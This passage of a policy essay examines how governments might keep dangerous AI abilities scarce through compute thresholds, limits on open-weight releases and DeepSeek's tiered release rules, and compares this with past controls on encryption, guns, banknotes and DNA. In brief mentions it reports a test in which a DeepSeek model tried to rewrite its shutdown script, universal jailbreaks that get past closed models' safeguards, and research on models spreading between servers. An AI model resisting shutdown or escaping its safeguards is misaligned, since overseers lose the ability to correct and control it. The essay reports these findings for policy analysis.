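Deciding which research to ban would be difficult, because much of the recent gain comes from better training data, and preparing data closely resembles ordinary software work. The number of skilled people would also matter less if AI systems could do the research themselves. Scher and colleagues say that once such systems exist, governments would have to control inference too, which would be more invasive.

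They have other doubts about their plan. A single discovery can bring years of progress with little warning. By one estimate they cite, the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary gains. A different approach to AI might need far less compute from the start. Some countries might refuse to join, and others might cheat. They also concede that governments could abuse the monitoring, though they think an unrestricted race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny. They expected the agreement to work if governments adopted it soon, but saw no political will for it.

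A narrower version of the idea has reached California's legislature. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a bill, introduced on December 7, that would cap the share of their computing power that the five fastest-moving companies can use to have AI systems build more capable successors. State officials would adjust the cap every quarter. The cap would slow only one source of better methods, and only at five companies, but it would not require watching individual researchers.

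### How many years the rules buy

How long a compute rule stays effective depends on how far the compute needed to train a model with the dangerous ability exceeds the threshold when the rule starts. If training such a model takes ten times the threshold today, the rule covers new developers of equally good models until training methods become ten times as efficient. If it takes only slightly more than the threshold, the rule may fail within months.

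The table gives the number of years until each event, assuming that only methods improve and that the cluster or card trains for one year.

| Yearly gain from better methods | A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today needs only 10²⁵ | Sixteen H100s can match today's 10²⁵-FLOP models | One gaming card can match them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 3.6 | 7.5 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 60 times | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

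A fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore covers an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today for roughly one to two years, or about seven months at the fastest rate. A regulator that lowers the threshold every year can cover the ability for longer, but after about two to four years at the slower two rates, it would have to find every owner of a $500,000 cluster. Within about five to eight years, it might have to cover people who own a single gaming card, though the practical obstacles to training at home could delay this.

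These years apply only to people who have to train the model themselves, not to those who can download an equally good one.

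## Regulating the few developers who publish weights

Millions of people can run a strong open model, but few organizations can train one and publish it. A government could therefore regulate release decisions without regulating users. If that worked, premise 5 would fail, because a regime covering a handful of companies could keep a dangerous ability from millions of people. This approach would work only for abilities that no published model has yet.

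### Who publishes, and why

About six developers, five Chinese and one American, have published weights for models that trailed the best closed ones by less than a year. The Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and probably MiniMax, and the American one is probably Meta, with Muse Spark Open. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. The count excludes OpenAI because its gpt-oss is now sixteen months old and, as FutureSearch notes, was deliberately positioned far below OpenAI's best models. The count could be off by a few, because companies such as France's Mistral and South Korea's LG also publish weights and may be less than a year behind.

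Z.ai kept its main model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, a director there, said that DeepSeek's success with R1 changed the leadership's mind by showing that a company could become famous by publishing its weights and still earn money by selling access. He added that American customers don't trust a Chinese company's servers, so Z.ai has to publish its weights to sell there. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, quote him and describe the government's reasons for supporting open weights. China is short of chips, and DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that it had only 5 percent of American computing power. Publishing lets developers everywhere improve Chinese models, and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to them. It also lets Chinese banks, ministries and the military run a model offline on secret data, without a supplier who could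 cut them off.

DeepSeek also gives reasons of principle, saying that open models speed up research and let outsiders inspect how they behave. It is hard to tell how much these reasons influence the company, because they fit its commercial interests so well.

Those interests can change. ByteDance keeps its models closed, Alibaba sells access to Qwen 3 Max without publishing its weights, and Meta has kept Muse Spark 1.1 closed. More companies may stop publishing even if no law requires it, but one remaining publisher near the frontier is enough to keep the open-weight lag short.

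### American controls on closed models

The United States has so far restricted closed models more than open ones. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licenses for exporting the weights of advanced closed models. The department exempted published weights because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. It dropped the rule that May, two days before the rule was due to take effect.

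A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). The Next Web reports that the framework does not cover open models.

On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. The models became available again on July 1. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which Lawfare reports it advertised as a model any company could download and run on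 its own hardware.

An order like this cannot work on published weights, because no company controls who uses them. Khawam thinks export controls can still help, "but only at the right chokepoints". These have to come before the weights are published. Anthropic favors blocking the sale of powerful chips to China and stopping large-scale distillation of American models. Either measure could slow Chinese developers, but those developers have come within months of the leaders despite existing chip controls.

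American law may also protect publishing weights. Courts have treated computer code as speech, so the government would need an exceptionally strong reason to block its publication in advance. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, some officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Anthropic objected that a ban would not reduce misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had chosen narrower measures, such as limits on what its own agencies may buy.

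### China's power over releases

Beijing could do much more, because most of the leading publishers are Chinese. It "certainly has the ability" to stop them from releasing weights, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?*. In July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their best models. The options included barring public release, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Yet President Xi Jinping encouraged open-source AI in a speech that same month.

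On October 16, the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would prohibit exporting technology for generating malicious code and restrict exporting technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). But it excludes technology that is already public, and open-source AI exports could qualify for automatic licenses, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. Exporters have had to register since the day of the announcement. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open releases by October 22, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

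CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open weights. So far the shift is mostly procedural, since an automatic license doesn't stop anyone from publishing. Companies kept publishing after the comment period ended on November 15, and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) lists a new open model from Alibaba among the news of December 4. But a government that registers every release can quickly start refusing some of them.

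At a roundtable in May, the Chinese scholar Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed that developers need only notify the authorities about basic models, but should undergo a security assessment before publishing frontier models and generally not publish models that affect national security. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because most people lack the computing power to threaten China with them. That argument is weak in the case of hacking, because each successful attack on Firefox by Ament and colleagues cost about $1,000 in computing.

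### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek published its own release rules on December 3. The company assesses each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek compares the model with the strongest open model and the leading closed models, then assigns one of three levels.

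| Level | Ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard safety checks |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | A documented safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

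DeepSeek will run these tests without the filters that protect its own online service. In tests by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40 percent of the time without filters and 12 percent of the time with them.

The levels depend on what other companies have released, so the same model can face looser rules a few months later. Suppose DeepSeek has a model that hacks as well as the best closed ones, which puts it at L3. When the closed models improve, DeepSeek's model drops to L2. If Z.ai then publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek's drops to L1, and DeepSeek can publish it without the committee's approval. This is reasonable if one more model with an ability that is already public adds little danger. But if every developer adopted the same rule, a single reckless release would loosen the conditions for all of them.

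The policy also relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits, and DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full safety analyses. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will always keep voluntary promises like DeepSeek's when safety conflicts with profit.

### The case for open release

On June 12, every organization that relied on Fable 5 lost access to it because one government gave an order to one company. No one can cut off an organization this way if it has the model's weights. A hospital or city government that runs its own model also keeps sensitive records on its own machines, and can use the same version for as long as it likes.

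On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies defended open models in a joint letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI and Google signed it a few days later. The letter compares open models to open-source software, which supports most of the internet and which developers around the world can study and improve.

With open weights, researchers can examine and change a model directly, without the developer's permission. Air and colleagues, for example, needed weights they could copy to test whether a model could spread between servers. Defenders can use open models too, as Hugging Face did during the 2026 break-in. Competition from open models also keeps prices down and gives customers an alternative if a closed developer treats them badly.

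Restricting one company's model may not keep an ability from attackers. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether such limits control the ability itself or only who can use it easily. Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview kept a similar ability from the public for less than five months. Closed models can also fail to stop malicious users. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in closed models from xAI and Google. These are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. And if only one country restricts its publishers, users can switch to another country's models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules against open models would hand leadership in them to other countries.

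### The case for restricting a few releases

Most of these advantages do not depend on publishing every model. A hospital can get its independence from a year-old model, and researchers can learn a great deal from one that is no good at making weapons. A narrow restriction could therefore keep most of the benefits and prevent the most harmful releases.

The main reason to hold back a dangerous model is that publication can't be undone. Anthropic calls open models without dangerous abilities "a public good", but disputes the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and worries that in biology it may help attackers more.

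Anthropic sells closed models and has never published a model's weights, so it would gain from restrictions on competitors that do. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses it of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. But people without that commercial interest also favor restrictions. The Chinese scholar Huang Li wants to bar developers from publishing any model whose weights could help someone learn how to make biological or chemical weapons.

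R Street's objection is strong when an equally capable model is already public, but much weaker when a model is the first released with a new ability. In May, people without access to Mythos Preview had no open model that was as good at hacking. A rule limited to first releases could also exempt most developers, since few are ever the first to publish a model with a dangerous ability.

### Tests and staged release

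Anthropic proposes mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, in every country including China. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system in which the results of a risk assessment determine how openly a developer may release a model. A developer whose model did badly might offer it only through its own servers, or remove dangerous biology from the training data and try again.

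Testing open models would be fairer than banning them all, but CNAS points out that nobody can reliably measure dangerous abilities, and that an open model that passes a badly designed test will spread worldwide. Testers also have to try training the model further, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Staged release gives defenders time even if the tests miss something. The developer first offers the model to selected partners, who use it to find and fix flaws, and publishes the weights later. Z.ai did this for two weeks with GLM-5.3. A six-month stage would have given defenders roughly twice the head start they had with Mythos Preview, but honest users would also have had to wait.

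### How long a few companies can hold the line

A rule about releases fails as soon as one capable developer breaks it. Suppose each developer independently has a 5 percent chance per year of publishing a dangerous model despite the rule. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 26 percent with six developers, 79 percent with thirty, and over 99 percent with a hundred.

At present, the developers' decisions are far from independent. Five of the six likely publishers answer to Beijing and one to Washington, so two governments could regulate nearly all of them. In September the two governments set up a dialogue and an incident channel for advanced AI, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Anthropic thinks they might cooperate to prevent AI-made biological weapons, because these would endanger China too. Commercial rivalry makes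 a wider agreement harder, since either country could win customers by publishing weights when the other withholds them.

Even a perfect agreement between them would become less effective as training got cheaper. At the low and middle estimates of progress, a dangerous model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $1 million in three to five years. Over a hundred developers could probably already spend that much by 2025, assuming the 324 models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP by then came from developers with about three each. Some of these developers would be in countries outside the agreement. Restricting releases could therefore extend the head start from roughly half a year to a few years, but probably not much longer.

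Post-training could end it sooner, because a group could add a dangerous ability to an open model for a small share of the original cost and publish the result. Developers have already published a great many altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen, including one from Rio de Janeiro's city government in June. A regulator could not test them all before release. It could ask Hugging Face and other large hosting sites to screen what they store, so that it again had only a few companies to oversee. People could still share the files elsewhere, as someone did with Meta's LLaMA in 2023.

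## What governments did when other dangerous technologies became cheap

Controls on training and release might keep a dangerous AI ability scarce for a few years before ordinary people can use it. Governments have faced this kind of spread before, with encryption, gun-making, banknote printing, explosives, synthetic drugs and made-to-order DNA, all of which once took experts or a large organization. Governments lost almost all control over some of these and kept considerable control over others.

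### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, the most advanced American methods were secret and were used mainly by soldiers, diplomats and spies, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). General-purpose computers that could run such methods cost millions of dollars at the time. Then academic researchers published strong methods, and by the early 1990s anyone with a home computer could use them.

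The National Security Agency first sought legal power over cryptography research. It hoped that an expert committee would recommend restrictions, but the committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency for an opinion. Export controls worked much better. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain how these controls also weakened encryption in the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and selling two versions of every product would have been expensive, so companies sold the weak version to everyone.

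The government measured strength by the length of the key in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and so the work of trying them all. Under a 1992 deal, companies could easily get permission to export products with 40-bit keys, which a personal computer of the time could break in about a month. A 56-bit key would have taken the same computer about 65,000 (2¹⁶) times as long, or more than 5,000 years.

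In 1993 the government offered a compromise called Clipper, an encryption method with an 80-bit key. It was much stronger than the existing standard, but federal agencies would hold copies of the keys so they could read messages when needed. Hardly anyone adopted it. According to New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars*, the evidence against all such schemes was overwhelming by 1997.

The US government also failed to stop people from publishing encryption code. The programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A grand jury investigated for over a year and then dropped the case without explanation. Meanwhile, MIT's university press printed the program's code as a book, in type that a computer could easily scan, and the government didn't challenge it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein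 v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued the government in 1995, arguing that he had a free-speech right to publish an encryption method without a license. He won twice, but the appeals court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case. The government then changed its rules, and the court dropped the matter. American courts therefore never settled whether a government can stop people from publishing dangerous code, which is one reason the legal status of model weights is still unclear.

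The United States loosened its encryption export rules in steps. In 1996 the Commerce Department took over regulation of most encryption exports from the State Department, which had treated them as weapons. In September 1998 the government freed products with 56-bit keys for export. From January 2000 companies could export keys of any length to most customers after a one-time review, and programmers who published their source code only had to notify the government.

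Cheaper computing partly explains this defeat. RSA, the best-known public-key method, dates from the late 1970s, but home computers were too slow to run it well until about 1990. Cheap computing also ruined the compromise over short keys. In July 1998, privacy campaigners found a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that had cost them less than $250,000. The government freed 56-bit exports two months later, but by then customers wanted 128-bit keys.

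Strong encryption ran on home computers for most of a decade while export controls still limited what companies could sell. Diffie and Landau give the internet more of the credit for ending the controls, because it created a huge commercial demand for security and made information harder to contain. Programmers around the world were also writing open-source software together, so there was often no single company for the government to regulate. European countries moved away from American policy after learning how much the United States spied on their communications. Even the US military wanted ordinary commercial software with good security, because custom products cost too much. Diffie co-invented public-key encryption and opposed the controls, so he isn't a neutral historian, but the sequence of events supports his account. Cheap computing made the controls easier to evade, but governments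 did not give them up until business was being lost.

People who give this explanation usually add that the outcome was benign because encryption favors the defender. If an attacker's computers become a thousand times faster, a user can restore the old level of safety by adding ten bits to the key, which takes almost no extra computation. Progress in computing therefore helped the people protecting messages more than the people trying to read them. Diffie and Landau also report no evidence that encryption contributed to the intelligence failures before the attacks of September 11, 2001.

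Strong encryption still does some harm, since ransomware gangs use it to lock hospitals' files. But the controls on it did damage too. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys that the controls had required in the 1990s, which attackers could by then break cheaply. A government that restricts a mainly defensive technology makes its own citizens less safe, and the same would be true of restricting AI models that mainly help defenders. But AI has no general rule, like the one about key length in encryption, that guarantees a cheaper model will mainly help defenders.

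### Home-made guns

In 2013 a Texas group published the computer file for a plastic pistol that people could make with a 3D printer. The State Department told the group to take the file down, under the same kind of export rules it had once used against encryption. People had already downloaded the file about 100,000 times in two days, and copies stayed available elsewhere.

The number of 3D printers in the world has grown from about 30,000 in 2012 to over 3 million, and some now cost only a few hundred dollars, according to Lieb (2026), in *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*. In 2017, American police told the federal government about roughly 1,600 ghost guns (home-made guns without serial numbers) that they had recovered in crimes. By 2023 the yearly figure was almost 27,500. Nobody knows how many of these came from printers, because the figures also include guns assembled from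 kits. Some of the rise may reflect better reporting.

Governments have mostly stopped trying to control the design files for printed guns and now regulate gun parts and possession. A 2022 federal rule, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2025, treats many gun kits as guns, so their sellers have to add serial numbers and check buyers' backgrounds. Eleven states generally prohibit printed guns, and six more require serial numbers on them. Under such laws, the police can charge someone for having an unmarked gun even if they don't know where the design came from.

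California, which has some of the strictest laws, recovered 17 percent fewer ghost guns from crimes in 2025 than in 2024, and 37 percent fewer than in 2021, according to *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). Gun homicides in the state also fell by 19 percent in 2025, so that year's drop in ghost guns may reflect a general fall in gun crime rather than the effect of the laws.

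In 2026 New York and California went further and passed laws requiring 3D printers to compare each design with a library of gun parts before printing it and reject anything too similar. The requirement starts in 2029 at the earliest. Udinmwen (2026), in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, notes that existing machines are exempt and that the California rule can't take effect until an industry standards body acts.

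Engineers disagree about whether this can work. A company that sells software for comparing shapes told Lieb that the technology is mature. The head of the printing industry's association supports the laws but says they are "not going to work", because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere. In *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, Stevenson (2026) thinks reliable detection is impossible, since many gun parts have the same shape as harmless ones. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block pipes and wall hooks.

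Even if the laws fail, printed guns add only limited danger. One gun can kill a few people or, in a massacre, dozens. Americans already own hundreds of millions of guns, so printing one mainly helps people who can't legally buy a gun or who want one the police can't trace.

### Banknotes

Central banks faced a similar problem with color copiers, which led to machines that block certain jobs. In 1985 only two companies sold color copiers, for more than $40,000 each. By 1993 a home user could buy a decent scanner for a few hundred dollars and a basic color printer for $1,000 or less, according to the National Research Council's *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993). The value of counterfeit American notes made on office copiers rose from $1 million in 1990 to between $6 million and $8 million in 1992.

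Before digital printers became cheap, counterfeiting took special equipment and training in printing. Professionals had to print large quantities to recover their costs, which helped the Secret Service trace the notes to their source. With cheap printers, many tiny operations replaced a few large ones. In the nine months from October 1992, the Secret Service saw 205 cases of ink-jet counterfeiting, with an average of only 11 notes each. Less than 20 percent of the counterfeiting operations that the authorities shut down in 1995 used digital equipment, compared with 93 percent in 2001. A typical amateur was perhaps 18 years old, worked alone and made a few notes at a time, according to the National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007).

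Central banks could not watch everyone with a printer, so they worked with the manufacturers. *Software detection of banknote images* (Murdoch, 2006) describes how copier makers built in a detector for a pattern of small circles that many countries print on their notes. If the copier detects the pattern, it does not print. Later, software companies and makers of home printers voluntarily added a different detector, which a group of central banks had begun developing in 2000.

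This covered nearly every machine without a list of owners, because only 21 companies made color copiers and printers in 1992. The industry was almost entirely Japanese and could negotiate through a single trade association. Timing also helped. The United States had about 30,000 color copiers in 1992, and forecasters expected up to 110,000 by 1996, so most of the copiers in use by then would be new.

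The detector is deliberately lenient. A technical analysis, *Software Detection of Currency* (2004), reports that it seemed to let doubtful images through rather than risk blocking innocent ones, and that Adobe had rejected earlier versions because they blocked too much. A determined person can get around it, and it mainly stops casual users who would try copying a note only if it were easy.

The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group also says that the system does not track how people use their computers. But under a second arrangement between manufacturers and the authorities, many color laser printers add a code of microscopic yellow dots to every page, which helps the police identify people. *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*, from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), reports that an EFF team decoded the dots from one line of printers and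 found the date, the time and the printer's serial number. *Tracking dots in printers* (2016) uses government documents to trace the dots back to about 1993 and finds no sign of any public debate. By 2007, the European police agency Europol was handling more requests about other printed documents than about forged euros. Officials had justified the dots as a way to fight counterfeiting and then used them to investigate other crimes, and critics of built-in controls on AI hardware fear a similar expansion.

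It is hard to say how much the detectors achieved. Nextgov's *How Inkjet Printers Are Changing the Art of Counterfeit Money* (2014) reports that digital printing accounted for less than 1 percent of fake American notes in 1995 and nearly 60 percent of those recovered in the United States in fiscal 2013. The National Research Council's figure for 2005 is about 56 percent, by value, of fakes passed inside the country. So amateurs kept printing after the detectors arrived. But all the fakes recovered in fiscal 2013 totaled $88.7 million, less than a hundredth of 1 percent of the dollars in circulation. The ECB's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) counts 14 fakes for every million genuine euro notes.

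Several other defenses also helped. Governments redesigned their notes with features that printers can't easily imitate, shops caught most amateur fakes at or near the till, and the Secret Service won convictions in over 90 percent of its cases. None of these defenses came close to stopping every counterfeiter, but together they kept losses tolerable because each fake that got through cost a shopkeeper perhaps $20.

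### Explosives and drugs

Anyone with an internet connection can now find recipes for explosives. The ingredients have stayed the same, and some have ordinary uses in homes and gardens. The European Commission lists attacks with home-made explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016, Manchester and London in 2017, and Lyon in 2019.

The European Union's *Regulation 2019/1148* (2019), which has applied since February 2021, restricts the chemicals rather than trying to remove the recipes. Members of the public can't buy restricted chemicals in high concentrations without a license, and some countries don't issue licenses. Countries that do must first screen the applicant, including for a criminal record, according to EUbusiness. The regulation also added two chemicals to the restricted list and requires shops and online marketplaces to report suspicious purchases. Professional users can still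 buy what they need, so the rules affect a small part of the trade.

It is hard to show that this works, because the attacks were already rare. At an average of one a year, there is a 37 percent chance that a given year passes without an attack even if the law has no effect. It would take three years without an attack to make luck an unlikely explanation, with a probability of about 5 percent. The same problem would arise with any rule against biological attacks, which are much rarer.

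There is far more data on drug laws. Small American laboratories used to make methamphetamine from pseudoephedrine, a common ingredient of cold medicines. States began to restrict sales of pseudoephedrine in 2004, and a federal law followed in 2006. Shops had to keep it behind the counter, limit how much each customer bought and record who bought it. Police found roughly 24,000 laboratories and related sites in 2004 but only about 7,000 in 2007.

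Part of that gain was lost by 2010, when the number had risen back to roughly 15,000 as users learned to make very small batches and recruited friends to buy the medicine for them. Meanwhile, large criminal groups in Mexico supplied more and more of the American market. When Mexico also restricted pseudoephedrine, they switched to a method that doesn't need it, and American users never ran out. The restrictions were worthwhile because they reduced the fires and poisoned houses that home laboratories caused, but they moved production abroad without ending it.

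Governments also have to keep adding to their lists of restricted chemicals. In September 2026 the EU began to control nine more drug ingredients, eight of them linked to just four synthetic stimulants, according to the EU's drugs agency (EUDA, 2026).

Substitution may be less of a problem with weapons than with drugs. A drug producer who loses an ingredient can use the income from millions of customers to hire a chemist to find another. A lone attacker has no such income, and a failed attempt to buy the ingredient may already have alerted the police. Restrictions on materials have worked best against amateurs and less well against organizations with money and patience. Amateurs are also the group that a cheap AI adviser would enlarge most.

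### Synthetic DNA

Laboratories used to copy genes from living organisms, but now they can send a sequence to a company and receive the DNA by mail. This DNA cost several dollars per base, the unit of the genetic code, in the early 2000s and less than ten cents per base by the late 2010s. The price of a gene with 1,000 bases therefore fell from thousands of dollars to under $100, which any of the world's many thousands of biology laboratories can afford.

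For most of this period, governments left companies to control dangerous orders themselves. Many of the larger ones agreed to compare orders with the sequences of known pathogens and to check who their customers were. The MIT test with the 1918 flu sequence, which nearly every provider failed, showed the weakness of a voluntary system. Companies that do these checks are also at a disadvantage against competitors that skip them.

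Laboratories can now buy benchtop machines that make DNA, so they don't have to place an order that a supplier would see. Graphics cards similarly let people run AI models without using a cloud company.

On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced its earlier guidelines with a policy that covers both synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of 50 bases or more with software that a federal agency has tested. Apart from limited offline use, new benchtop machines must run only jobs that approved screening software has authorized. The software will report flagged orders directly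 to the FBI or other authorities. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not apply to private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money, and a future president could change it. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to every supplier.

Biologists interviewed by the journal *Science* see other gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but worries that the agency in charge lacks the money to do it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks a plotter could still get around the limit of 50 bases. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules cover only new benchtop machines. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or exchange machines already in laboratories, but this is voluntary. She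 adds that people can alter existing organisms without ordering synthetic DNA, and wants more money for vaccines and hospitals.

Other countries are moving in the same direction. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding duties for suppliers in December 2025. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to meet them.

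By 2030, Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological security, wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen their orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests, according to Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. Suppose 80 percent screen and nine in ten of those recognize a dangerous order. An attacker who picked one supplier at random would have a 28 percent chance of getting the order. An attacker who tried five would have an 81 percent chance of getting it from at least one, but a 99.8 percent chance of being flagged by at least one.

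Even the target is therefore a weak barrier, but it could be a very good alarm if someone investigates each flagged order quickly. The alarm would also work only if attackers could not tell which suppliers were careless, so Monrad and colleagues want public reports to leave some uncertainty about that.

### How the cases compare with AI

| Technology | Physical chokepoint that remained | Which side it favors | Harm from one failure | Similarity to AI models |
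|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | None | Defense | Usually small | High: a file, but one that any computer can run |
| Printed guns | Kits, some metal parts, ammunition | Attack | A few deaths, occasionally dozens | High: a file that needs a cheap machine |
| Banknote copying | A few makers of printers and software | Defense, once notes improved | About $20 | Partial: a few companies make the machines |
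| Explosives | Ingredients | Attack | Dozens of deaths | Low for the model, high for what its user must buy |
| Synthetic drugs | Ingredients, until producers replaced them | Neither | One more batch of drugs | Low |
| Synthetic DNA | Suppliers and machine makers | Attack | Possibly millions of deaths | High: a file that needs special equipment |

Governments failed to recall published files in both cases where they tried, encryption software and gun designs, and AI weights are just as easy to copy. The outcome then depended on whether people had to obtain anything physical to use the files. Encryption software ran on computers people already owned, and the government gave up trying to control it. Guns require parts and ammunition, which police can still find.

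AI models fall between encryption and DNA synthesis. A trillion-parameter model needs expensive hardware that most people rent, so the companies that own the hardware are in much the same position as DNA suppliers. A model that fits on a gaming card is closer to encryption in 1995, because people already have the machine at home. As costs fall, each ability moves from rented hardware to home machines, usually within months. DNA synthesis is also moving to benchtop machines, but more slowly, because someone has to build and sell each one.

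The banknote detectors would be hard to adapt to AI chips, although their nearly universal coverage through a few manufacturers makes them the most appealing precedent. A copier only has to recognize a known set of images, but a chip performs the same kind of arithmetic whether a model is writing a poem or a software exploit, so the manufacturer has no fixed pattern to build in. Gun parts are already much harder to recognize than banknotes, and harmful uses of an AI model are harder still. A chip could more easily enforce a simpler rule, such as the renewable authorization that Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

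New chips with such a rule would soon outnumber the old ones, as new copiers did in the 1990s. That would help less with AI because old graphics cards, unlike old copiers, can do more each year as the models they run improve.

These controls differ most in how much failure people could accept. Counterfeiters, drug producers and gun-makers evade them every day, and societies live with the results. In the coverage formula, the tolerable number of failures *e* was in the thousands a year or more, so a control that stopped half the attempts was useful. Hacking with AI has been similar so far. DNA screening is the only one of these controls meant to prevent a catastrophe that a single evasion could cause. The first binding American rules for it are a month old, so there is no record yet of how well they work.
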